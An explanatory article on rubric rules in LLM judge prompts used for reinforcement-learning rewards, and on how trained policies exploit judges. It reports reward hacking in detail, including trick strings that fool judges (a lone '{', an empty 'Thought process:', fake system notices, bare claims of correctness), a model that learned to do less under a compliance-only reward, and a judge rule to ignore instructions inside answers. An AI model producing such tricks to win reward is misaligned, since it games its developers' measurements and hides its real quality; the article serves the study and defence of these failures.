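# Inclusion and exclusion rules in LLM judge prompts, and how well they resist gaming in training

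## What is an LLM judge, and why do its counting rules matter in training?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's responses. The practice spread after the release of GPT-4 as a cheap way to evaluate finished models on questions with many acceptable answers. Developers now also use judges during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, an LLM judge can give each one a numerical score called a reward, and the training process adjusts the model to produce more of whatever earned high rewards.

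The policy is the model being trained. The judge, which some papers call a verifier or a grader, works from a judge prompt that contains instructions, the question, the policy's response and, usually, a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, most often weighted, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. The prompt includes rules about what earns credit and what does not. A loose rule produces some wrong grades in an evaluation, and in training it also changes the policy's later responses.

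### Where judges are used

Many tasks need no judge because a short script can check the result, as when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has a test suite. But a script may fail to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that common checking scripts recognised only 86% of correct mathematical responses on average. Some developers therefore ask a judge to compare the policy's answer with the reference answer.

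A script can't grade medical advice, creative writing or answers to research questions by comparing them with a reference answer. As Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a response can differ from the reference answer and still be good. It can also be good in one respect and bad in another. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality as qualities that matter at the same time.

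The older solution was to collect human choices between pairs of responses and train a separate reward model to predict them. That takes many comparisons, and the resulting model tends to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric at least puts the standard in writing, where people can read and amend it. Training with rubrics can also produce better models. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric-guided judging with a judge that gave each response a mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

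The written rules used in this kind of training began as general principles and became steadily more specific. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used about ten broad principles. A model compared pairs of responses against a principle, and a preference model trained on those comparisons supplied the reward. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI to decide what harmful means. They broke the desired behaviour into small yes-or-no statements, for instance that a refusal contains a short apology or that it contains judgmental language, and added an LLM grader's verdicts on these directly to the reward. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI gave every prompt its own rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided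 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe this history as a move from criteria that apply to every input to criteria that depend on the input. By August 2026, *Rubric Dropout* called rubric-based training with an LLM judge "a standard way" to train models on tasks without verifiable answers.

The medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released has about 20,000 prompts, each with 7 to 20 criteria, all written by a language model. That makes roughly 140,000 to 400,000 criteria, which is probably too many for anyone to proofread.

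### The training loop

Most later work follows the same pattern as the experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, receives a question and writes 16 responses, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, grades each response against the rubric for that question, and the response's grades are combined into a single score between 0 and 1. A training algorithm then uses the scores to adjust the policy, and the cycle repeats with other questions.

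The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second model to estimate the expected score for each question. GRPO drops that model and uses the group's average score instead. It subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become about −1.2, 0, 0 and +1.2. The update then makes the best response somewhat more probable and the worst somewhat less so, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged.

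Three features of this procedure matter for anyone who writes rules for a judge.

Within a group of responses to the same question, only differences in score affect training. If every response receives the same score, the group provides no training signal, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of judges and other automatic checkers. A criterion therefore has no effect if every response satisfies it, but it can have a large effect if it separates responses for a bad reason.

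In its basic form, GRPO also rewards a response as a whole, so it reinforces every word of a high-scoring response equally, whether the word improved the answer, had no effect, or only raised the judge's score.

The policy does not need to see the rules. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it received only the question, not the rubric, so it could learn about the rules only from its scores. The wording of a rule therefore affects training only through the judge's verdicts, and a clause that the judge ignores has no effect.

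### Inclusion rules, exclusion rules and false credit

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. One criterion in the rubric reads: "Tells the parent to have the baby examined the same day."

An *inclusion rule* states what the judge should count towards credit. Here it might be "Count any wording that makes the urgency plain, such as 'go to the emergency department now'." Without it, a strict judge might reject a good response for not using the words "same day".

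An *exclusion rule* specifies what the judge must not count, or must count against a response. One example is "Do not count general advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist."

*False credit* is credit the judge gives to a response that does not meet the criterion. An example is when the judge marks the criterion as met for a response containing "keep an eye on the temperature and call your doctor if you are worried".

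*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. For example, after many rounds of training, the policy ends every health answer with "call your doctor if you are worried" because that sentence keeps earning points, but its advice is otherwise no better than before. This requires no cunning, because training made the sentence more probable after it happened to raise scores.

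Some exclusion rules are separate criteria. For example, a *negative criterion*, or pitfall, could deduct points if the response "Recommends aspirin", since aspirin is dangerous for young children. Researchers also call a criterion *presence-based* if a response meets it by containing something, such as the same-day examination, and *absence-based* if a response meets it by leaving something out, such as an aspirin recommendation or a false statement.

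### Why a rule that grades well can train badly

A judge that handles 999 responses in 1,000 correctly and wrongly accepts the other because of an odd phrase is excellent for grading a fixed set of responses. But even a modest training run could reward that phrase many times. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained their policies for 300 steps with 256 responses per step, or 76,800 responses per run. At one in 1,000, the phrase would appear about 77 times even if the policy never changed, and GRPO makes it more probable each time it earns a reward.

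GRPO's adjustment of scores within a group can make that push strong. If all eight responses to a hard question are wrong and the judge mistakenly accepts one, that response scores 1 and the others score 0. GRPO then adjusts the 1 to about +2.5. If the judge had accepted six of the eight, each of those six would have received only about +0.5. A single wrongly accepted response to a hard question can therefore push the policy several times as strongly as a correct answer to an easy one.

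According to Lyu and colleagues, a policy can start to exploit a pattern only if it produces that pattern and the judge rewards it. A test on a fixed set of responses checks only whether the judge rewards the patterns in that set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Early in training, high scores tend to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual responses, where nobody has checked that the score still matches quality.

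Huang and colleagues observed this with a small judge for mathematics answers, which they had trained further on examples with correct verdicts. On a fixed test set, this training raised the share of the judge's acceptances that were right from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers it recognised from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used the judge in reinforcement learning to recheck answers that a script had rejected. After roughly 450 rounds with no apparent problems, the training reward rose sharply, while the score from a separate check by GPT-4o diverged from it and eventually fell steeply. Many of the policy's answers had become gibberish or a single character such as "{", and the judge was accepting them.

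The original judge had lower test scores but was not visibly exploited in the same training. It was still not safe, because it accepted many such tricks when Huang and colleagues tried them on it directly. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover them. Lyu and colleagues later repeated the comparison after teaching the policy the tricks beforehand. On hard problems, the policy exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original in one.

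The type of error seems to matter more than how often it occurs. Gupta and Joshi's survey compares two results. In work by Lv and colleagues, a model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly passed answers that contained the trigger word "python", and the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt dropped to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. Random errors mostly slow learning down because the policy can't cause them, but it can learn to trigger an error that depends on something in the response. The survey also reports a run in which 94.26% of all outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", with no solution after them.

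These are extreme cases from mathematics, where a collapsed answer is easy to spot. In open-ended tasks the drift can be subtler, since a response may stay fluent and relevant while it picks up habits the judge scores too highly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response showed one chosen feature, such as praise of itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. In five of those six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps. In the other two settings, the policy did not learn to exploit the bonus, probably because it hardly ever produced the feature to begin with.

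### Judge error and rubric omission

A policy can earn undeserved reward through a *judge error* or a *rubric omission*. In a judge error, the judge misapplies a sound rule. In the example of the baby with a fever, this would happen if the judge credited a response that says only "call your doctor if you are worried" with urging a same-day examination. A rubric omission can produce undeserved reward even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, a response might urge a same-day examination and list the warning signs, but give a dangerously wrong dose of paracetamol. If no criterion covers dosing, the judge can apply the whole rubric correctly and still award full marks.

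Mahmoud and colleagues call these faults "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations", and they have a way to tell them apart. To find judge errors, they give the same responses and rubric to a reference panel of stronger judges, which never supplies any reward, and look for credit that the training judge gave but the panel did not. To find omissions, they have strong judges compare responses without the rubric. If those judges prefer a response that ranks lower under the rubric, the rubric is probably missing something.

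Judge errors and missing criteria need different remedies. Using a better judge reduces judge errors, and did so substantially in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. A more careful judge may even apply an incomplete list more faithfully.

In practice, it can be hard to separate a judge's error from a flaw in the criterion. Suppose the criterion had said only that the baby should be seen "promptly", and the judge accepted "within a few days". The panel would probably reject that, and the method would record a judge error. But one more sentence in the criterion might have prevented it, using far less compute than a larger judge. The panel can also be wrong. Its members are language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat their verdicts as a stronger reference, not as the truth. If all of them make the same mistake as the training judge,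 there is no disagreement to reveal the false credit.

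## What forms do inclusion and exclusion rules take?

Several judge prompts used in training share their wording with the grader of HealthBench, which OpenAI wrote to evaluate finished models. Mahmoud and colleagues used one version of that grader's prompt for both their training judge and their reference panel. The judge receives the question, the response and the whole numbered rubric at once, then writes an explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. The prompt has separate rules for criteria with several parts, criteria that list examples, and negative criteria.

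### Three rules from HealthBench

Under the *compound rule*, the judge must consider every part of a criterion, and "if any of the criteria is not met, the answer should be false". Suppose a criterion for the baby with a fever reads "Tells the parent to have the baby examined the same day and explains why fever is riskier at this age". A response that urges the examination but doesn't explain the risk gets no credit for that criterion.

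The *example rule* makes an exception for criteria that contain "such as", "for example" or "including". A response doesn't have to give every example they list. The prompt illustrates this with a criterion about saving electricity at home that lists a lower thermostat setting, LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices. A response that mentions only LED bulbs meets the criterion.

The *polarity rule* for negative criteria requires the judge to report "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good". If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, the right verdict is false, and the response loses no points. Without this rule, a judge might take "met" as praise and mark concise responses true and verbose ones false. Concise responses would then lose points instead of verbose ones.

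All three rules come from OpenAI's original grader, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health subset of the benchmark, reprints in full. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version, uses the same text. Both copies preserve a misprint, "Only return true is all of the criteria are met", where Mahmoud and colleagues have "if". *EvoRubrics* (2026), another project that uses the compound and example rules in reinforcement learning, also has "if". The examples for the polarity rule also appear in *RubricHub* (2026), the dataset that supplied the rubrics for the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. The training prompts therefore inherited any gaps in OpenAI's rules, and such gaps matter more in training than in evaluation.

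Mahmoud and colleagues depart from HealthBench by grading the whole rubric in a single call. HealthBench's judge grades one criterion per call, which can mean 10 to 20 calls for one conversation, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for a public evaluation library. Using a single call seems to have made little difference to accuracy. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria one at a time instead, agreement with expert labels changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

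They also replaced HealthBench's illustration of the rule about examples with a stricter one. In the original, the criterion says that iron supplements can upset the digestive system, with effects such as nausea, vomiting and constipation. A response that mentions only cramps passes, although cramps are not on the list. In the newer illustration, the response names one of the listed examples. The rule has the same wording in both prompts, and it excuses a response from giving all the examples but leaves open whether it may give none. *NPCBench* (2026), an evaluation of cancer-care reasoning, narrows this gap a little by requiring that the response still satisfy the "core clinical concept".

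Under the example rule, a policy in training gets the same reward for naming one example as for naming them all, so a rubric writer who needs all three side effects should not write "such as".

The compound rule has the opposite drawback. If a criterion has three parts, a response earns zero unless it covers all of them, so GRPO gets no signal that two parts are better than one. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, recommends splitting "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters" into two criteria. Parts should stay together only if one is of little use without the other, like a longitude and a latitude.

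Criteria with several parts are common. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) identified 4,310 in the medical benchmark LiveMedBench, about a quarter of its criteria. Roughly two-thirds of these listed alternatives, any one of which was enough. Applied literally, the compound rule would fail a response that gave only one alternative. Most judges will probably interpret these lists as intended, but a phrase such as "at least one of the following", which HealthBench Professional uses, makes the meaning explicit.

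The polarity rule depends on how the rubric writer phrases a ban. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses the HealthBench convention and also asks the judge for a probability, which should be close to zero if the flaw is absent. *CoCA* (2026) includes examples of bans phrased positively, such as "Avoids mentioning strawberries", which counts as present when the response does not mention strawberries. Either convention works, but mixing them can reverse the score. If "Avoids recommending aspirin" had a weight of −4, a judge that applied the polarity rule perfectly would deduct four points from every response that safely avoided recommending aspirin.

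The polarity rule had no effect in the main training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues because every weight was positive. The few bans in those rubrics took the positive form, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

### A shorter prompt with fewer rules

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter prompt, with the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge. The prompt has an example rule and a polarity rule, each one line long. For a pitfall, the judge should "return true if the response exhibits the undesirable behavior". The prompt has no compound rule, so the judge has to decide whether meeting half of a two-part criterion is enough.

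The prompt ends with "No explanations." Omitting explanations makes grading cheaper, but nobody can check why the judge gave credit. Mahmoud and colleagues used their judge's explanations to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake.

The judge in *OPD Before RL* also sees the weight of each criterion, with a minus sign marking pitfalls. One rubric, for a question about neck pain from phone use, takes off 5 points if the response "does not advise on seeking professional help" for symptoms such as worsening headaches or numbness. Because the flaw is an omission, even an empty response has it. The criterion is in effect an inclusion rule written as a penalty, and its double negative is easy to misread. *NPCBench* separately instructs the judge to return true in such cases only when the required information is absent.

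Neither the short prompt nor the longer one has a rule about claims a response makes about itself. If a response to the worried parent ends with "All the warning signs are covered above", the judge has no instruction to disregard that sentence or to check that the response actually covers them. The compound rule requires a response to meet every part of the criterion, but it does not define what counts as evidence. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit this gap.

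Some developers have tried to prevent gaming with explicit rules. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes the rule "Require substantive correctness, not tone, headings, or topical overlap". Mahmoud and colleagues report that He and colleagues proposed adding criteria against such gaming to the rubric itself.

### Matching an answer to a reference

Lyu and colleagues print the prompts of seven judges that compare mathematics answers with a reference. Four of the judges share a template by Huang and colleagues, which contains the policy's answer and the reference answer but not the question. The judge returns 1 if the two are mathematically equivalent. It returns 0 if they are not, or if the policy's answer is "nonsensical (e.g., a random string)".

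The equivalence rule is an inclusion rule because it accepts a correct answer in any notation. The nonsense rule is an exclusion rule. It is logically redundant, since a random string can't be equivalent to a number. Its only use is to stop judges that would otherwise accept such strings, and it does not always work. With this prompt, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 84.7% of 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B, with the same prompt and settings, never accepted it.

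The template for xVerify, a small judge built for this task, has rules for responses with several answers. The judge should check whether later answers correct earlier ones, then grade the final answer, and reject the response if that answer is unclear. A policy therefore can't get credit just by listing many candidates, one of which matches.

The template for another specialised judge, General-Verifier, includes the instruction "Do not solve the question by yourself". This makes the judge less likely to replace the reference with its own, possibly wrong, solution, but it also means that an error in the reference will go unnoticed.

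Some rules exclude text before the judge sees it. Lyu and colleagues gave the judge only the last answer that the policy had boxed as its final result, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if there was no box. The judge therefore doesn't see any persuasive text around a boxed answer, but it can see a paragraph of such text when nothing is boxed. All the trick strings that the researchers planted in training were unboxed.

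### Deductions from full marks

In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to obey a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, even when a user's request conflicts with it. Their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded each response twice, with one prompt for compliance with the system prompt and another for usefulness to the user.

To score compliance, the judge picks up to three of the system prompt's most important requirements. It starts from 1.00 and subtracts a penalty for each violation. The penalty is typically 0.50 for a major violation (0.40 if borderline, 0.70 if catastrophic) and 0.10 for a minor one. The judge rounds the result to the nearest 0.05.

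In one of the paper's examples, the system prompt tells the model to act as a teacher of eleven- and twelve-year-olds, never give answers, and always reply with a question. A pupil asks for the eight parts of speech. Listing them is a major violation, and a response that does so would typically score 0.50. If its tone were also wrong for a supportive teacher, it might score 0.40. These fixed penalties are meant to make scores more consistent, so that chance differences do not become a training signal.

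The prompt also restricts what the judge may call a violation. The system prompt must state or clearly imply the requirement, and the violation must be "directly observable" in the answer. An ambiguous or contradictory instruction does not count as a requirement. The judge must also ignore any instructions inside the answer, and a separate line reads "Do NOT reward verbosity". But a claim such as "This answer follows every rule" is not an instruction, so the prompt does not stop the judge from accepting it.

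These restrictions protect the policy from penalties for imaginary faults, but they all favour the response when there is doubt. The score starts at 1.00, so a response that breaks no rule gets full marks even if it does very little, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Chen and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B on the compliance score alone. On test cases where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, its compliance rose from 0.61 to 0.85, while its usefulness fell from 0.35 to 0.21.

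Usefulness also fell on the cases with no conflict, from 0.39 to 0.27, and the other three models they trained this way lost usefulness on those cases too. So the loss isn't only due to conflicts in which obeying the developer means disappointing the user. The policies probably learned to do less because it was safer.

The usefulness prompt counteracts this. The judge averages its marks for correctness, completeness, practical value and clarity, and the prompt includes anchors, which describe what certain scores mean. For example, a partly helpful answer with important omissions scores 0.50, and a refusal without a valid reason scores 0.00. The full method maximises usefulness while holding average compliance at about 0.70. With both scores in use, Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.70 for compliance and 0.56 for usefulness on the conflicting cases.

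Because the judge can select only three requirements, a response to a system prompt with five rules can break the other two without lowering its score. The judge might also select different rules for different responses to the same question, which would make their scores hard to compare.

### The scoring formula is part of the rule

Once the judge has marked each criterion, a formula turns its verdicts into a reward. The formula determines how much a response gains by avoiding a flaw. Take this rubric for the baby with a fever:

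- +5: Tells the parent to have the baby examined the same day.
- +3: Lists warning signs that need emergency care.
- −4: Recommends aspirin.

In the *all-weights formula*, Mahmoud and colleagues add the weights of the positive criteria the response meets to the weights of the flaws it avoids, then divide by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs (here 12).

Wang and colleagues add up the weights of all the criteria that the response meets, so a flaw subtracts points. They then divide by the sum of the positive weights only, which is 8 here. HealthBench also uses this *positive-weights formula*.

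| Response | All-weights formula | Positive-weights formula |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4/12 = 0.33 | 0/8 = 0 |
| Urges the examination, no aspirin | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Urges the examination, recommends aspirin | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| Only recommends aspirin | 0/12 = 0 | −4/8 = −0.50 |
| Urges the examination, lists the signs, no aspirin | 12/12 = 1 | 8/8 = 1 |

The all-weights formula scores a −4 for "Recommends aspirin" exactly like a +4 for "Avoids recommending aspirin", so an empty answer gets a third of the marks for not recommending aspirin. Under the positive-weights formula, an empty answer gets no marks, and recommending aspirin loses half of the available marks instead of a third.

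Yet the two formulas have the same effect in standard GRPO. For any one rubric, the second reward is the first rescaled and shifted, and GRPO removes both changes when it normalizes scores within each group. For example, if a group contains the empty answer, the two that urge the examination with and without aspirin, and the complete one, their normalized scores are about −1.09, −0.78, +0.47 and +1.41 under either formula. The credit for an empty answer therefore does not by itself train a policy to give empty answers.

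An empty response can still score highest under both formulas if the policy rarely earns the positive points. If three of four responses only recommend aspirin and the fourth is empty, the empty one gets about +1.73. Penalizing an omission, as the neck-pain rubric does, avoids this problem because an empty response also incurs the penalty.

The choice of formula matters in some training setups. Some variants of GRPO do not divide by the standard deviation, and then the aspirin has a larger effect under the positive-weights formula. Many setups also combine the rubric score with other rewards, such as the penalty Wang and colleagues applied to responses that were too long. A length penalty of 0.1 equals 0.8 rubric points under the positive-weights formula and 1.2 points under the other, so it favours short answers more strongly under the second formula.

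A minimum score of zero would do more damage. It would raise the aspirin-only answer from −0.50 to 0, the same score as the empty answer, so training would no longer favor the useless answer over the harmful one. Inspect Evals avoids this by letting single responses score below zero and limiting only the final average to between 0 and 1.

The formula also affects how large an improvement appears. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench responses with both formulas. From the base model to a late checkpoint, the score rose 48% under the positive-weights formula (from 0.212 to 0.314) and 15% under the all-weights formula (from 0.474 to 0.545).

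### Rule forms and their gaps

| Form | Purpose | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compound rule: every part must be present | Denies full credit for part of an answer | Partial progress earns nothing, and a literal judge may fail lists of alternatives |
| Example rule: "such as" lists are open | Accepts a response that gives only some of the examples | One example earns as much as all of them |
| Equivalence rule | Accepts a correct answer in any wording or notation | A related but different answer may pass |
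| Negative criterion with a polarity rule | Takes points off for a flaw | It covers only the flaws on the list, and confusion about the signs reverses it |
| Penalty for an omission | Requires content and gives an empty answer no free credit | The double negative is easy to misread |
| Substance rule: tone, headings and topic are not enough | Denies credit for surface features | The judge must still recognise substance |
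| Nonsense rule | Rejects meaningless answers | Some judges accept them anyway |
| Final-answer rule | Stops a policy from listing many candidates | A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning |
| Ban on solving the question | Holds the judge to the reference answer | Errors in the reference go unnoticed |
| Observable violations only | Prevents penalties for imaginary faults | Responses that do very little are safest |
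| Fixed deductions from 1.00 | Makes scores more consistent | An unhelpful answer that breaks no rule gets full marks |
| Limit on the number of requirements | Concentrates the judge on the main ones | Breaking any other requirement costs nothing |
| Ban on instructions to the judge | Blocks text such as "give 1.0" | Plain claims of compliance get through |
| All-weights formula | Keeps every reward between 0 and 1 | An empty answer earns credit for the flaws it avoids |
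| Positive-weights formula | Gives no credit for merely avoiding flaws | A minimum score of zero would hide serious flaws |

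## How does a policy find a loophole, and what happens when a rule closes it?

How soon a policy exploits a gap in a judge's rules depends on how often it writes responses that fall into the gap and how often the judge credits them. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the two rates and called the product *exposure*. In their experiments, the policy nearly always first exploited the gap with the highest exposure at the start.

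### Exposure

The first rate, *propensity*, is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern before training begins. The second is the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Multiplying both by the number of responses per training step gives the number of rewards the pattern earns per step, on average:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

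Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. In 4% of them, it does no work and just writes that an advanced algorithm has confirmed the answer. The judge accepts 30% of these responses, which gives 256 × 0.04 × 0.30, or about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. In another 0.5% of responses, the policy writes only "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 90% of the time. This adds 256 × 0.005 × 0.90, or about 1.2 more per step.

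The claim about the algorithm earns rewards more than twice as often as "Thought process:", even though the judge nearly always accepts "Thought process:". Those rewards make the claim more common, so it earns still more. Testing only the judge would make "Thought process:" look like the bigger problem.

Exposure helps explain why Huang and colleagues saw exploitation with their improved judge but not with the original. Lyu and colleagues measured how easily two of the tricks fooled each judge. The improved judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. With the same starting policies, the tricks therefore had much higher exposure under the judge that looked better on ordinary answers.

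### Fourteen planted tricks

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that used tricks often enough for a short run to show anything. Their policy, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever used them. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns they tracked. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, it would have rewarded a trick only about once every 36 steps.

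So they planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with trick strings. Thirteen of the fourteen patterns came from Huang and colleagues, including empty symbols, gibberish, fake system notices and bare claims that the answer is correct. The other, from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is an opener such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these rates rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared once at each rate. Because the same judge graded all three versions, the effect of the policy's habits could be separated from that of the judge's weaknesses.

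Before training, the researchers sampled each starting policy thousands of times to measure propensity. They also measured exposure by trying one fixed string per pattern on each judge across 471 problems.

Seven judges graded the 36 main runs. Four of them each graded six runs, one for every combination of the three policies with a hard and an easy set of problems. The other three graded nine runs between them, all on hard problems, and the last three runs were controls with nothing planted. The policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts beforehand, and the easy ones in five to seven. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy on 100 problems, twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind were up by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

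### Which pattern came first

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2, with one run counted in both groups. In the other 5 runs, it had neither.

False-positive rates from testing the judge alone are still a decent guide to which patterns are dangerous, though they predict poorly which one the policy will exploit first. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one in about 94% of comparisons, and a higher exposure in about 97%.

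Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before onset, and the fitted curve predicts onset near step 90 for an exposure of 3.1. In the main runs, no pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step became widespread.

Because the planted strings made up a large share of the fine-tuning examples in those runs, about a quarter, Lyu and colleagues ran six more with only two patterns planted, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern while either the false-positive rate or propensity favoured the other. The pattern with higher exposure took off first in all six. In two of these runs, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%, but the policy produced "{" roughly four times as often, and "{" took off first, at step 40.

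"{" led at first, but "Thought process:" took off at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced it in both by step 300. This happened because GRPO compares each response with the others in its group. Early in training, most of the group are honest attempts at a hard problem, which usually fail, so both tricks beat the average. Once "{" fills the group, the average rises to the rate at which the judge accepts "{", and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. The false-positive rate then becomes the better predictor of which pattern wins, provided the policy still produces the other pattern. In another of the six runs, the policy had already stopped producing the pattern with the higher false-positive rate, and the first winner stayed.

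### Why tricks paid off only on hard problems

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation. In the first ten steps, the judges accepted 14.7% of trick responses on both sets, but each accepted trick had a larger effect on the policy when the problems were hard.

Researchers call the adjusted score that GRPO computes for a response its *advantage*. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight responses, each accepted response gets

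advantage = √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

An accepted response scores 1, which is 1 − *q* above the group's average. The standard deviation of the eight scores is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7), and dividing 1 − *q* by it gives the formula.

Early in training, the judges that the policy could fool accepted about 21% of all responses to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones. The formula gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.81 on hard problems and 0.70 on easy ones, so an accepted trick counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

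Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts, in proportion to 1/√(*q*(1 − *q*)). Leaving it out would not remove the difference here, because that weight is only about 18% larger at an acceptance rate *q* of 21% than at 64%. Most of the difference comes from subtracting the average, since an accepted trick lies 0.79 above the average of a hard group and 0.36 above that of an easy one.

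Subtracting the average also means that a trick gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's ordinary answers. On easy problems, a trick that works 30% of the time competes with answers that pass 64% of the time, and training suppresses it. Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score:

propensity × (false-positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. In a secondary analysis, this score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it gives less weight to patterns on easy problems.

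The second score also changes how the two patterns in the worked example compare. If ordinary answers pass 21% of the time, a trick that works 30% of the time is only slightly better than an honest attempt. The two patterns then score almost the same, despite exposures of 3.1 and 1.2. If ordinary answers pass 26% of the time, "Thought process:" scores twice as high as the claim about the algorithm. Exposure is therefore least reliable for a common trick that the judge accepts only slightly more often than ordinary answers.

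### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair by repeating four of the runs on hard problems with one pattern blocked. A program recognised and rejected the pattern every time, while the judge graded everything else as before.

This is the best case for an exclusion rule because the judge cannot ignore it. One judge in these runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, was already instructed to reject nonsensical answers, but on 90% of problems it still accepted an empty claim of correctness that mentioned theorems without stating any.

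The researchers picked runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different winners once the pattern was gone, and they recorded the predictions beforehand.

In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which a test of the judge would have flagged as its worst flaw. The policy exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited in the original run.

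In the other two runs, they blocked the pattern the policy had come to exploit in the original run. This delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other, and then the policy exploited a different pattern. With Huang and colleagues' improved judge, the new pattern was the one with the next-highest exposure, as predicted.

In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, exposure wrongly predicted that the policy would use fake system notices. The judge accepted these on only 30% of problems and accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the notices gained almost nothing. The policy instead learned to claim authority, with lines such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct," which had ranked third by exposure. Exposure correctly predicted the winning exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none.

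A delay of 10 or 20 steps is short in a run of 300. The rule worked perfectly, but it lowered the false-positive rate of only one pattern, and the judge's other weaknesses remained. A rule that the judge follows only half the time would not close even that loophole. According to the fitted curve, halving a pattern's exposure from 4 to 2 would move the onset from about step 70 to about step 140.

How much a rule achieves therefore depends on how easily the policy can find another pattern that the judge accepts. These four runs were a harsh test because the researchers had planted 14 patterns and the judges accepted several of them.

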